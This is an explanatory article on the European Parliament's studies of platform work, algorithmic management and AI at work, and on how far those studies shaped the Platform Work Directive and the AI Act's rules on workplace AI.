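# European Parliament studies on AI, algorithmic management and working conditions

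## Who commissions the studies and how they can affect a law

The European Parliament, the directly elected institution of the European Union (EU), adopts EU laws jointly with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Since 2016, the Parliament has published studies on how digital platforms, monitoring software and artificial intelligence (AI) change working life. University researchers and consultancies wrote most of them, and most went to the Committee on Employment and Social Affairs (EMPL), which prepares the Parliament's positions on labour law.

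In the same years the EU made its first rules on the subject. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who get paid work through a digital platform, such as ride-hailing drivers and food couriers. The AI Act, also of 2024, classes AI that employers use to recruit or manage staff as "high-risk", which subjects it to duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. A third law may follow. The European Parliament's *Human Work in the Digital Age* (2026), EMPL, a background note for a meeting in April 2026, predicted that the Commission would address algorithmic management in all workplaces in a planned Quality Jobs Act. It is hard to establish how much the studies influenced this legislation, partly because many other bodies were publishing research on the same questions at the time.

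### Algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to do all or part of a manager's work. In a warehouse, for example, a worker may carry a scanner that shows the next item to fetch and how many seconds the trip should take, then logs the actual time. At the end of the shift, the system compares the logged times with the targets and lists the slowest workers for the supervisor, who may warn them or give them fewer shifts. Foremen used to assign the work, set its pace, and record and evaluate it themselves.

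None of this needs AI, because subtraction is enough. *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*, from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, uses an equally broad definition that covers computer-programmed procedures that coordinate labour in an organisation, whether or not they use AI. The breadth matters in law because the AI Act covers only systems that meet its definition of AI. A warehouse system that uses a fixed formula could fall outside the Act even though workers face the same targets and the same list.

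*Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of EU workers affected at 42.3%, based on the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey. EMPL's April 2026 note puts it at about 26%, based on the same survey. The figures presumably differ because they rest on different selections of survey questions, so either one is hard to interpret without knowing what it includes.

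### How an EU law comes about

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can normally propose an EU law. Before proposing a major law, it usually prepares an impact assessment, which compares the options and sets out the evidence for the preferred one. It publishes the assessment with the proposal, which then goes to the Parliament and the Council. In the Parliament, one committee usually takes the lead, and one of its members, the rapporteur, drafts the amendments. The Council prepares its own version, and the two sides negotiate a text that both can adopt. A regulation, such as the AI Act, then applies directly across the EU. Member states must write the requirements of a directive, such as the Platform Work Directive, into their national law, which is called transposition.

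The Parliament cannot propose a law itself, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it ask the Commission to propose one. It does this in a legislative own-initiative report. According to Daniel Cooper, a lawyer at the firm Covington, the Commission then has three months to answer. If it agrees, it must submit a proposal within twelve months or announce one in its next work programme. If it refuses, it must explain why in detail.

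A request therefore puts pressure on the Commission without binding it. On 17 December 2025 the Parliament asked for a law on algorithmic management in its resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), which has the same title as the study by De Micheli and colleagues. The Brussels news service Agence Europe reported that the Commission welcomed the resolution in March 2026 but avoided committing to legislate.

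Commission staff may use a study in the impact assessment for a proposed law, a rapporteur may take amendments from it, or members of the Parliament (MEPs) may base a request for a new law on it. Commission staff also have their own research, so the Parliament's studies can influence a law most directly through the Parliament's amendments and requests.

### Policy Departments, EPRS and STOA

Three parts of the Parliament produce this research. One is the Policy Departments, units of the administration that supply committees with expertise. The European Parliament's *Policy departments and other sources of expertise available to committees* sets out the procedure. A committee's coordinators, the MEPs who speak for each political group in it, decide what to order. The Policy Department then has its own staff write the text, or commissions outside researchers and oversees their work. Studies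 are normally presented at a committee meeting, where MEPs can question the authors without having read the document.

Officials sometimes write material themselves as well as overseeing outside authors. Susanne Kraatz, the official responsible for *The platform economy and precarious work* (2020), by Hauben, Lenaerts and Waeyaert, also co-wrote the short briefing that presented some of its results to EMPL in advance. Older studies can be hard to trace because the unit that serves EMPL has changed its name more than once. In 2016 it was Policy Department A, for economic and scientific policy. By 2019 it had become the Policy Department for Economic, Scientific and Quality of Life Policies. EMPL now shares a department with the transport and housing committees.

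Committees can also ask a separate body, the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), to check the Commission's impact assessments, evaluate laws already in force, or estimate what a new EU law would add, according to its *Expertise for better law-making*. Its European Added Value Unit makes these estimates, often under the label "cost of non-Europe", meaning the cost of leaving a matter to the member states. The unit ordered the 2025 study by De Micheli and colleagues to support EMPL while the committee prepared its request for a law. Such a study begins from an initiative that MEPs already favour. It can still find against the initiative, but it is not the inquiry that first put the subject on the agenda.

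STOA, the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, consists of 27 MEPs who oversee longer-term work on technology. EPRS's Scientific Foresight Unit manages the projects. The panel requested *AI and digital tools in workplace management and evaluation* (2022), by the labour lawyers De Stefano and Wouters. Philip Boucher announced the study on the EPRS blog in *STOA study on the use of artificial intelligence in workplace management* (2022), describing it as a source of policy options for several pieces of legislation. STOA's earlier project, *Digital automation and the future of work* (2021), ended with a call for a "Digital Social Contract". Neither project focused on a single bill, so their effect on any one law is harder to trace.

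All three kinds of study carry a disclaimer. Policy Departments state that the opinions are "the sole responsibility of the authors" and do not necessarily represent the Parliament's official position. EPRS and STOA describe the document as background material for MEPs and their staff, and also say its content is the authors' responsibility. News items tend to omit the disclaimer. For example, the headline *European Parliament releases report*, from CEPIS, a federation of computing societies, credits the Parliament with a literature review by two researchers. The Parliament's own position is in the texts its members vote on, such as amendments and resolutions.

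### The main studies

The documents range from short reviews to original fieldwork. Schmid-Drüner (2016), working inside the Policy Department, reviewed existing literature in *The Situation of Workers in the Collaborative Economy*. For *The Social Protection of Workers in the Platform Economy*, Forde, Stuart and colleagues (2017) surveyed 1,200 platform workers and interviewed 50 experts in eight countries. In the briefing *Health and safety in the workplace of the future*, Cabrelli and Graveling (2019) described employers mining emails and keystrokes to profile their staff, and repeatedly asked for more research on the effects. *Improving working conditions using Artificial Intelligence* (Deshpande, Picken and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known study in the series but among those with the least evidence, drawing on 25 written sources and five interviews.

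Two later studies for EMPL cover AI among other subjects. Danesi and Konle-Seidl (2022), in *Digitalisation and changes in the world of work*, updated the committee's members on research about digitalisation. Makarevičienė, Nightingale and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum health and safety requirements for the protection of mental health*, compared national rules on mental health at work. Their comparison is relevant to psychosocial risks, which are features of a job, such as constant monitoring or excessive pace, that can make people ill. In 2024 EPRS published a briefing on the risks of AI and algorithmic management at work. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, summarises it as a case for combining regulation with other measures. EMPL's note of April 2026 cites the studies of 2021, 2023 and 2025, and none more recent.

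| Date | Authors | Subject | Requesting body | Issuing unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Schmid-Drüner | Workers in the collaborative economy | None on the cover | Policy Department |
| 2017 | Forde and colleagues | Social protection of platform workers | EMPL | Policy Department |
| September 2019 | Cabrelli and Graveling | Health and safety and new technology | EMPL | Policy Department |
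| September 2020 | Hauben and colleagues | Platform work and precariousness | EMPL | Policy Department |
| June 2021 | Deshpande and colleagues | AI and working conditions | AIDA | Policy Department |
| May 2022 | De Stefano and Wouters | AI in managing and evaluating staff | STOA Panel | EPRS |
| September 2022 | Danesi and Konle-Seidl | Digitalisation and work | EMPL | EPRS, according to a library catalogue |
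| May 2023 | Makarevičienė and colleagues | Mental health at work | EMPL | Policy Department |
| 2024 | EPRS briefing | Risks of AI at work | Unclear | EPRS |
| October 2025 | De Micheli and colleagues | Algorithmic management in all workplaces | European Added Value Unit, in support of EMPL | EPRS |

The catalogue entry for September 2022 deserves some caution, since reviews of this kind for EMPL usually come from a Policy Department.

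The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), not EMPL, requested the 2021 study, and the title page has the words "Requested by the AIDA committee". The study is easy to attribute to EMPL because working conditions are EMPL's field and the Policy Department that issued the study also served EMPL. RAND Europe, the research institute that carried out the work, names only "the European Parliament" as the client on its web page, *Improving working conditions using artificial intelligence*. EMPL cites the study in its 2026 note under the Policy Department's name, with no mention of AIDA.

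This difference affects where to look for a study's influence. AIDA was a temporary committee mandated to examine AI's effects on the economy, including skills and employment. It could produce a report and recommendations but had no bill to amend. Such committees can still influence the Parliament. Research Professional News' *Special committees are the European Parliament's "agile" lobbying tool* traces a call by MEPs for more AI research funding to AIDA's report. EMPL, by contrast, negotiated the Platform Work Directive for the Parliament, so a study given to its members could inform a legal text much more directly.

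### Three checks for influence

A resemblance between a recommendation and an article of law proves little by itself. Three checks make the comparison stricter.

The simplest test of whether a study could have influenced a legal text is whether it existed first, though this alone doesn't prove influence. The relevant text is often an early draft rather than the final law. EMPL published its draft report on algorithmic management on 12 June 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), while De Micheli and colleagues completed their manuscript in October. Unless they shared interim results, their study cannot be the source of the draft's ideas, but it could have affected changes between June and the Parliament's vote in December. Completion dates matter as well as publication dates, because a committee may see a study before it is published. Hauben and colleagues finished theirs in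 June 2020, three months before it appeared.

The next check is whether the Commission's impact assessment, the explanatory text at the front of its proposal, or the Parliament's reports and resolutions cite the study. For platform work, the central document is the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021), which accompanied the proposed directive. On algorithmic management, EMPL's background note of April 2026 cites the EPRS study, but the note is not a legislative document and came four months after the Parliament's vote. A citation is good evidence that the drafters knew of a study. It is weaker evidence that they changed anything because of it, since officials also collect references for decisions they have already made. The lack of a citation is even weaker evidence that a study had no influence, because an MEP who hears a researcher in committee can table an amendment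 the following week without naming anyone.

The hardest check to pass is originality, which requires a provision to match a recommendation that the drafters could not have found elsewhere. They usually had many other sources. The European Commission's *Study exploring the context, challenges, opportunities, and trends in algorithmic management* (2025) came out in March 2025, seven months before De Micheli and colleagues completed theirs. On platform work, Kilhoffer, De Groen and colleagues (2020) had described the problems and the national responses by March 2020 in *Study to gather evidence on the working conditions of platform workers*. Their team included Hauben, Lenaerts and Waeyaert, who wrote EMPL's study of September 2020, so the three researchers' ideas could have reached a law through either study.

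Researchers also speak to MEPs directly. IEU Monitoring, a news site on EU affairs, reported that De Stefano was on a panel about AI and the labour market before members of both AIDA and EMPL. To credit a particular study with influencing a law, one would want to find something distinctive from the study in the law, such as an unusual threshold, a specific list of prohibited data or a turn of phrase.

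Several of the Parliament's studies are literature reviews, which will rarely pass the originality check because they collect other people's proposals. A review can still persuade a committee that a familiar idea is sound enough to put into an amendment. A comparison of texts could not detect this influence, and testimony from the rapporteurs and their staff would be better evidence of it.

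## The platform work studies and the Platform Work Directive

EMPL first studied platform work under the name "collaborative economy". In 2016 Schmid-Drüner described this as an economy in which platforms act as brokers between peers, but noted that businesses also used them to outsource tasks to large pools of people. She then oversaw the committee's 2017 study, in which a team at the University of Leeds examined what protection these people have when they fall ill or run out of work.

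### The Leeds survey of 2017

The Parliament paid €130,000 for the research, according to the project record of Forde and colleagues. The team posted its questionnaire as a paid task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, Clickworker, CrowdFlower and Microworkers, websites where people do jobs that take seconds or minutes, such as matching pictures. It collected 1,200 responses in March and April 2017, about a quarter from each site.

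This was a practical way to reach people missing from official registers, but the sample was not random, and the team did not recruit through any delivery or ride-hailing platform. Forde and colleagues argued that the survey still had wider coverage because many respondents also found work on other kinds of platform. For the 50 interviews, they chose people for their expertise and asked them to suggest others. Most were union officials, platform founders, academics and civil servants in Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom.

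Four of the researchers published a fuller analysis of the same survey two years later, in *Work and social protection in the platform economy in Europe* (Joyce, Stuart and colleagues, 2019). Their analysis covers 1,232 usable responses, about 30% of them from Americans. Median pay was $6 an hour, and the median respondent worked 16 hours a week on platforms. Platforms were the only source of work for 32% of respondents. The table compares this group with respondents who also had another job.

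| Share of respondents reporting | Platform work only | Another job as well |
|---|---|---|
| No health insurance | 35% | 17% |
| No sickness insurance or leave | 68% | 37% |
| No old-age benefits | 73% | 48% |
| No unemployment protection | 77% | 56% |
| Long-term unemployment in the past five years | 47% | 11% |

Chris Forde, the lead author, concluded in Leeds University Business School's *How to make the ‘gig’ economy work for everyone* that the more a worker relies on platforms, the less likely they are to have basic protection. The later analysis supports this only in part. Joyce and colleagues used a single regression to estimate how motives, job quality and protection were each linked to dependence on platforms, holding the other factors constant. Sickness cover was the only individual type of protection that still distinguished the two groups. Long-term unemployment was a stronger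 predictor, associated with about five times the odds of depending on platforms.

The pooled percentages probably also overstate the gaps in continental Europe, because respondents from North America, the UK and Ireland were more likely to report no protection than respondents from the rest of Europe. The British Sociological Association's *'Little improvement for UK gig economy workers'* (2018) reported the widely repeated figure that British respondents' median pay was 47% below the national minimum wage, but only about 7% of the sample, fewer than 90 people, was British.

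The policy argument depended more on how the law classifies workers than on these numbers. Platforms usually treat people as self-employed, which excludes them from many protections. Those who qualify in principle often work too few hours or earn too little to reach the thresholds. The Leeds team therefore recommended that the EU review its legal frameworks. According to a later summary by Hauben and colleagues, the proposals were that the law should recognise economic dependency as well as subordination to an employer, and that in a dispute over status the company should have to prove that the worker is not an employee.

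By 2019 some of the team doubted that platform workers needed a separate law. Joyce and colleagues argued that platform work had much in common with other insecure work, and that new rules should be "similarly broadly drafted". The EU later adopted the Platform Work Directive, which applies only to platform work.

### The 2020 review: precarious work and control by algorithm

Hauben and colleagues reviewed the literature for EMPL, concentrating on the previous two years, and did no fieldwork. They defined precarious work as work that is "uncertain, unstable, and insecure", in which the worker bears the risks and has little protection. They sorted those risks into income, working conditions, health and safety, social protection and collective representation. Low-skilled and online workers were the most exposed.

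They traced much of the problem to unclear employment status. Courts normally look for subordination, where one person works under another's direction. This is hard to show when software assigns the tasks and the worker can log off. In seven Spanish cases about food couriers in 2018 and 2019, courts ruled four times that the riders were employees and three times that they were self-employed. Winning such a case can take years, and according to the review, litigation was unlikely to change the status of most platform workers.

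Their account of algorithmic management starts with the contract. A platform worker typically clicks to accept terms that the platform wrote and can change without consultation. The platform then collects data on location, time online and customer ratings, and uses them to allocate work. Few workers know what data it collects or how the data affect their next job. The consequences differ by type of platform. Refusing a task may not count against a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but it can lead to removal from a ride-hailing app. The review therefore treated access to data as a labour issue. For example, drivers who can obtain records of their time logged on can calculate the holiday pay they are owed.

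The study set out two legislative routes. One was a labour-law directive under Article 153 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which could include a presumption of employment. Its authors thought this would be difficult in the short term, because employers' organisations and some governments might resist a wider definition of "worker". The other route, which they preferred, was a regulation under Article 114, the legal basis for single-market rules. It would give every platform worker certain rights regardless of status, including timely information about terms, advance notice and an explanation of a suspension, access to dispute resolution, and the right to take their ratings to another platform. Because Article 114 cannot be used for the rights of employed persons, they also suggested a directive based on both articles.

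In the meantime, they proposed softer measures, including voluntary codes of conduct and an EU observatory on platform work. They acknowledged doubts in the literature about whether global platforms would regulate themselves.

### From resolution to directive

Hauben and colleagues opened their review by citing a promise from the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to look at ways to improve platform workers' conditions. Before proposing a law on working conditions, the Commission must consult unions and employers' organisations twice, first on whether the EU should act and then on the content. The Commission opened the first consultation in February 2021 and the second in June. The June paper already listed a rebuttable presumption of employment among the options.

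The Parliament adopted its resolution on platform workers on 16 September 2021, by 524 votes to 39 with 124 abstentions. MEPs asked for a rebuttable presumption of employment and a reversed burden of proof, but did not want every platform worker to become an employee automatically. They also called for human oversight of algorithms. This was an ordinary own-initiative resolution, so it did not trigger the Article 225 procedure for requesting a law.

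The Commission's proposal, published on 9 December 2021, would have presumed employment when a platform met two of five criteria, such as setting pay or supervising performance electronically. The Council wanted three of seven, while the Parliament wanted no such threshold. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, but too few governments supported it. The version negotiators agreed in February 2024 dropped the EU-wide list of criteria. The Council adopted Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on 14 October 2024 with no votes against and only Germany abstaining (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026).

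### The presumption of employment

Suppose a courier has signed a contract as a freelancer and claims to be an employee. Without a legal presumption of employment, the courier usually has to prove employee status, although the platform holds most of the evidence. Under the directive, the courier points to facts that indicate direction and control, such as fixed prices or penalties for refusing deliveries. If those facts are established, the law presumes an employment relationship, and the platform must prove that the courier is genuinely self-employed.

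A worker or a national authority has to start a procedure, because the presumption does not reclassify anyone by itself. Each country also applies its own definition of direction and control, taking account of the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, so the same app could be an employer in one member state and an intermediary in another. This is close to the situation the 2020 review criticised. The directive's main gain is that it shifts the burden of proof in every member state.

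### The rules on algorithmic management

The directive's third chapter regulates automated systems that monitor platform workers or make decisions about them. Most of the chapter also protects the genuinely self-employed. The EU could extend these protections to them because the directive has a second legal basis, Article 16 of the Treaty, which covers data protection.

*Banned data.* Article 7 forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data on a person's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, or to collect data while the person is not working or offering to work. Platforms also may not use these systems to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union, to infer traits such as ethnic origin, migration status or health, or to identify a person by comparing biometric data, such as a face scan,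 with a database of many people. The negotiators added the bans on prediction and biometric identification to the list in the Commission's proposal.

The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to tell workers in writing, by their first working day, which automated systems they use and what those systems monitor. Platforms must also explain the main parameters behind decisions and their relative importance. A courier might learn, for example, that acceptance rate counts for more than customer ratings. Workers' representatives receive more detailed information, as do national authorities on request. Workers may also take their data, including ratings, to another platform.

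*Human oversight.* At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect individuals, with workers' representatives involved. The staff who carry out these evaluations need the training and authority to override the system, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so. If they find a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or stop using it. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account.

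Under the Platform Work Directive, a worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. If the platform restricts an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a human review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

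*Health and safety.* Platforms must assess whether their systems create accident, psychosocial or ergonomic risks, and take preventive measures. They may not use the systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers. These rules cover only people with an employment relationship, so they do not protect a self-employed courier working to the same delivery target.

The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to inform and consult the representatives of their employed workers before introducing automated monitoring or decision-making systems or changing them substantially. The representatives may call in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs.

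### How much the studies contributed

EMPL had both studies well before the resolution and the Commission's proposal, so both pass the check on timing. But they did not put the subject on the Parliament's agenda. The Parliament had passed three relevant resolutions between January and July 2017, as Hauben and colleagues note, before the Leeds team completed its manuscript that November.

The 2020 review attributes the reversed burden of proof to the Leeds study, so the idea passed from one EMPL study to the next. That does not show that the resolution, the consultation papers or the impact assessment took it from either study.

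The case for direct influence fails because the legal presumption of employment was not original to the studies. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, recommended in 2006 that states consider one. Belgium, Portugal and the Netherlands had versions of it before the EU acted. A report on the website of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2018) proposed putting the presumption "at the heart of a directive". According to Joyce and colleagues, MEPs were working on a possible directive by 2019, and they connect those plans with a 2018 paper by the labour lawyer Martin Risak.

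On algorithmic management, the 2020 review comes closer to the final text. It called for rights for all platform workers regardless of status, including explanations for suspensions and portable ratings, and the directive provides versions of all these. However, the review's recommendations on data include only "specific rights on personal data protection", while the directive's most distinctive part is a detailed list of banned data. The EU also used a different legal route from the one the review preferred.

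Even the close matches may have originated with the Commission. Hauben and colleagues, who wrote the 2020 EMPL review, had helped to write the Commission's study by Kilhoffer and colleagues, dated 13 December 2019, which examined existing EU laws for gaps. They say their main legislative proposal is based on that study. For example, the directive requires platforms to declare work in the country where people perform it. The 2020 review had recommended registration and reporting, but it attributes that idea to the Commission's study, so Commission officials had no need to read the Parliament's version to find it. The review may still have mattered by giving MEPs the same evidence as the officials whose proposal they would amend.

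Courts and national governments probably did more to push the Commission to act. France's highest civil court ruled in March 2020 that an Uber driver was an employee, and Spain's Supreme Court ruled the same for a Glovo courier that September. By the end of 2021 the Commission had counted more than 100 court decisions on platform workers' status. In May 2021 Spain adopted a law that presumed delivery riders to be employees and required companies to inform workers' representatives about their algorithms. The Commission could therefore cite the Spanish law as a working example of both halves of its proposal.

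Platforms opposed this approach. Uber and Deliveroo had signed a voluntary charter on good platform work in January 2020, but Hauben and colleagues considered its commitments loosely defined. In February 2021 Uber called for rules that would let it offer drivers benefits while they remained self-employed. Despite this opposition, the Directive kept the presumption of employment, but without common criteria.

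### Transposition at the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The Commission urged them that day to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). All but four missed the deadline, Stawiska reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026).

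*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), published a day before the deadline, named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the countries that had adopted the required laws. About half of the other 24 were debating bills, and France was still drafting one. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) reports that four countries met the deadline and that Hungary was not among them. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is tagged in the article alongside the other three. In Poland, a draft law had appeared only by early November, after months of waiting, according to *Polska zmaga się z unijną dyrektywą o pracy platformowej* (Kowalik, 2026).

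The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. Until a country puts the directive into national law, a courier there generally cannot enforce it against a private platform, because a directive by itself binds only governments. Stawiska reports that unions that campaigned for these laws have warned that some countries plan to use transposition to weaken existing labour protections.

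## The 2021 study on AI and working conditions, and the AI Act

Outside platform work, the EU's main new rules on AI at work are in the AI Act. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and AIDA's study on AI and working conditions came out that June, so the study could have influenced the Act only while the Parliament and the Council were amending the proposal, before it became law in 2024.

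### The RAND Europe study

Deshpande and colleagues answered four questions for AIDA. The first two were what evidence there was on how AI would affect jobs, and whether AI could create decent jobs, meaning jobs with adequate pay, prospects, working time and quality of work. The other two were what opportunities and risks AI brought to working conditions, and what the EU and its member states were already doing about them.

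The researchers searched Scopus, Google Scholar and Google for English-language publications, prioritised work published after 2015 and work from high-income countries, and kept 25 sources. They also interviewed five specialists for up to an hour each. Two worked for EU agencies, Eurofound and EU-OSHA, which study working conditions and workplace safety. The others came from the International Labour Organization, the European Trade Union Confederation and Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. None represented employers or companies that make AI. The researchers noted that the Parliament had wanted a very concise study, and that much of the literature did not separate AI from automation in general.

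The 2021 study's job forecasts are a poor guide to which jobs are at risk today, because AI systems have since become very good at reasoning and programming. The study listed reasoning and creative work among the things AI could not do well, and expected lawyers and IT staff to remain in demand. It also cited a 2020 World Economic Forum survey, which estimated that by 2025 machines might displace 85 million jobs while 97 million new roles emerged. One interviewee said that employers have little reason to automate low-paid work while people do it more cheaply than machines, a point that depends less on the technology of 2021.

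The team found very little direct evidence on decent jobs. It expected the outcome to depend on national institutions, with workers more likely to benefit in countries that have strong collective bargaining.

### Evidence for and against AI at work

The clearest benefit was physical safety, because machines can take over dangerous or repetitive tasks. AI could also free people for more skilled work. In hospitals, for example, remote monitoring of patients' vital signs could give nurses more time to analyse data and coordinate with colleagues.

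The study's most specific example of a benefit to employees is a 2017 trial at IBM, which used an AI tool to identify why people were underperforming and to suggest training before it considered redundancy. About 3,500 of IBM's 80,000 employees in Europe improved and stayed, and the company saved $450 million in retraining and redundancy costs. The study mentions no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have improved anyway.

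Several of the risks came from the health and safety briefing that Cabrelli and Graveling wrote for EMPL in 2019. They had warned that workers could feel de-skilled and undervalued when AI takes over parts of their job, and that the remaining tasks might carry more responsibility and pressure. The briefing also supported the more hopeful claim that monitoring could help employers notice stress and burnout early. Another source, a survey, found that employees became less engaged when their employer adopted AI, even where relations had been good.

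The evidence on whether software reduces bias is mixed. Software that measures everyone in the same way could correct for a supervisor's favouritism, but software trained on past decisions can learn the prejudices behind them. Amazon's recruitment tool marked down CVs that mentioned all-women's colleges or contained other signs that the applicant was a woman, because men had held most of the technical jobs. Better data might fix that problem. But in the study's call-centre example, managers tended to use monitoring data to confirm opinions they already held, which suggests that even accurate measurements do little to reduce a supervisor's bias if the supervisor decides what they mean.

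### Where the surveillance evidence came from

Deshpande and colleagues took the call-centre finding from Moore's *Data subjects, digital surveillance, AI and the future of work* (2020), a study for the Parliament's STOA panel. They describe it as a result of introducing AI, but in that passage Moore discusses electronic monitoring and attributes the finding to publications from 1981 and 2011. The finding is therefore evidence about how managers use data, whether or not AI produced the data.

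Much of the other surveillance evidence also came through Moore, including all the physical effects that the RAND Europe team attributed to monitoring, such as repetitive strain injury and high blood pressure. Moore also supplied the examples of UPS workers who ignored safety rules to meet targets and truck drivers who skipped legally required breaks. In a 1993 experiment that Moore describes, people performed tasks better when nobody was watching them, in person or electronically. These findings give good reason to worry about intensive monitoring, but many are old, and AIDA received them through RAND Europe's summary of Moore's summary.

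Moore's study also had original material, including case studies of ten countries and interviews with workers. One call-centre worker discovered that managers were recording and commenting on private conversations between calls. Moore found the heaviest surveillance and psychological strain among content moderators, who review online posts, and among people who train AI systems.

Moore argued that individual consent means little when an employee cannot safely refuse the employer, so unions should take part in every stage, from deciding whether a tracking system is necessary to choosing, designing and checking it. Moore also wanted every member state to require co-determination, under which workers sit on company boards and share in decisions about working conditions. Kritikos (2020), in *Workplace monitoring in the era of artificial intelligence*, listed the duty to consult workers' representatives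 among the study's main conclusions.

### What the 2021 study recommended

The RAND Europe team was more cautious, concluding that the benefits and risks of AI for working conditions "remain hypothetical and not yet supported by empirical evidence". This matters because people often cite the study as evidence of AI's effects. The conclusion is also consistent with the surveillance material, which mostly concerned older technology.

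Deshpande and colleagues made four recommendations:

- invest more in digital skills, especially for people in routine, low-paid jobs;
- collect detailed data on how AI affects work in different countries, sectors and groups;
- update employment rules to address AI in hiring, promotion and dismissal;
- examine how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can protect workers from AI surveillance.

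The 2021 study suggested that the Parliament and the Council could adapt the GDPR's provisions on automated processing for this purpose. It did not draft legal text, set a threshold or name a practice to ban.

### Whether the study shaped the AI Act

The Commission had proposed treating employment as a high-risk use of AI before the study appeared, so the study cannot have put employment into the AI Act. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which set out plans ahead of a legislative proposal, already treated AI for recruitment as high-risk. The proposal of April 2021 then listed employment in Annex III, its catalogue of high-risk uses. Deshpande and colleagues cited both documents and called the proposal "particularly valuable". Their recommendation closest to the Act was to address AI in hiring, promotion and dismissal, all of which the proposal already covered.

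That leaves the later amendments. The table compares the proposal's employment entry with the one in the final *Annex III*.

| Use of AI | Proposal of April 2021 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Advertising vacancies, screening or filtering applications, evaluating candidates in interviews or tests | Targeting job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, evaluating candidates |
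| Decisions about the job | Promotion and termination | Terms of the working relationship, promotion and termination |
| Allocating tasks | Any task allocation | Allocation based on individual behaviour, personal traits or characteristics |
| Monitoring | Monitoring and evaluating performance and behaviour | Essentially unchanged |

The reference to "terms" widened the list, since terms can include pay, but the change to task allocation narrowed it. Software that gives each delivery to the nearest courier would have been high-risk under the proposal, but may now fall outside this part of the list if it does not take into account how individual couriers behave. The Council had already adopted the narrower wording in December 2022, before the Parliament settled its position. Neither change resembles anything specific in the RAND Europe study.

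Others also wanted a broader list. In June 2021, the month the study appeared, the union federation UNI Europa (2021) complained that the proposal covered too few uses of AI at work. The study's recommendations were so general that even a citation in AIDA's final report or an EMPL opinion on the Act would not tie the study to a particular amendment.

### The two studies of 2022

De Stefano and Wouters had a better chance of influencing the Act because their policy options came out in mid-2022, while the Parliament was still working on its amendments. They were also more sceptical than the RAND Europe team. In Boucher's summary, employers may introduce AI to improve working conditions, but the evidence suggests that this is the exception.

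De Stefano (2021), in *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, called the Commission's proposal "a threat to labour protection" and considered its safeguards for workers insufficient. One danger was that an EU law creating a single market for AI products could override stricter national rules on monitoring staff. Article 2(11) of the final Act addresses this by letting member states keep or adopt laws that are more favourable to workers and by allowing more favourable collective agreements.

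The final Act also adds to the proposal a ban on inferring workers' emotions and a duty to notify staff about high-risk systems. The Parliament's June 2023 version would have gone further, requiring employers to consult workers' representatives, with a view to reaching an agreement, before using such a system. The negotiators kept only the duty to inform them.

These changes moved the law in the direction De Stefano wanted, but that is weak evidence that the 2022 study caused them. De Stefano had made the case against the proposal a year earlier, and unions were also pressing for stronger rules. The Parliament's studies were not independent of one another either. Deshpande and colleagues had drawn heavily on a paper De Stefano wrote for the International Labour Organization in 2018, and Moore had cited De Stefano on collective rights. MEPs could have found the same arguments in any of the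 three studies.

EMPL's own 2022 study, a review of digitalisation research by Danesi and Konle-Seidl, appeared in September, nine months before the Parliament adopted its position on the Act. It could have had some influence, but this would be hard to trace in a legal text because the review is so broad.

### What the Act requires of workplace AI

According to Recital 57 in the Act's preamble, AI used in employment is classed as high-risk because it can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights. Companies that develop such systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. Employers that use the systems have their own duties, including assigning competent staff to supervise them.

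The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples of what the AI Act's high-risk list covers. One is a scheduling system that ranks shop or warehouse staff by punctuality, missed shifts, refused offers and ratings. The highest-ranked workers get the most important shifts, while the others may get fewer shifts and less pay. Another is a tutoring platform that suspends a tutor for a month after three weeks of scores below four out of five, and closes the account if the low ratings continue. The Commission counts closing the account as ending the working relationship, even though the tutor is self-employed.

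A system's intended purpose matters as much as the data it uses. The Commission places a parcel-tracking system outside the list if it detects delivery errors and alerts only the employee in charge, because any monitoring of workers is incidental. Using the same records later to rank drivers would fall within the list, because the company would be evaluating their performance. Moore had warned about such "function creep", the gradual use of data for purposes that workers never agreed to.

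Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it does not materially influence decisions. Such a system might perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions or do preparatory work. For example, the Commission would exempt software that only schedules interviews, and a tool that checks anonymised records of past hiring for signs of bias.

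The exemption never applies to profiling, which means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as reliability or performance at work. A background-check system that labels applicants "high risk" therefore does not qualify, even if a recruiter reviews the results. Because so much personnel software evaluates individuals, the exemption is narrower than it appears.

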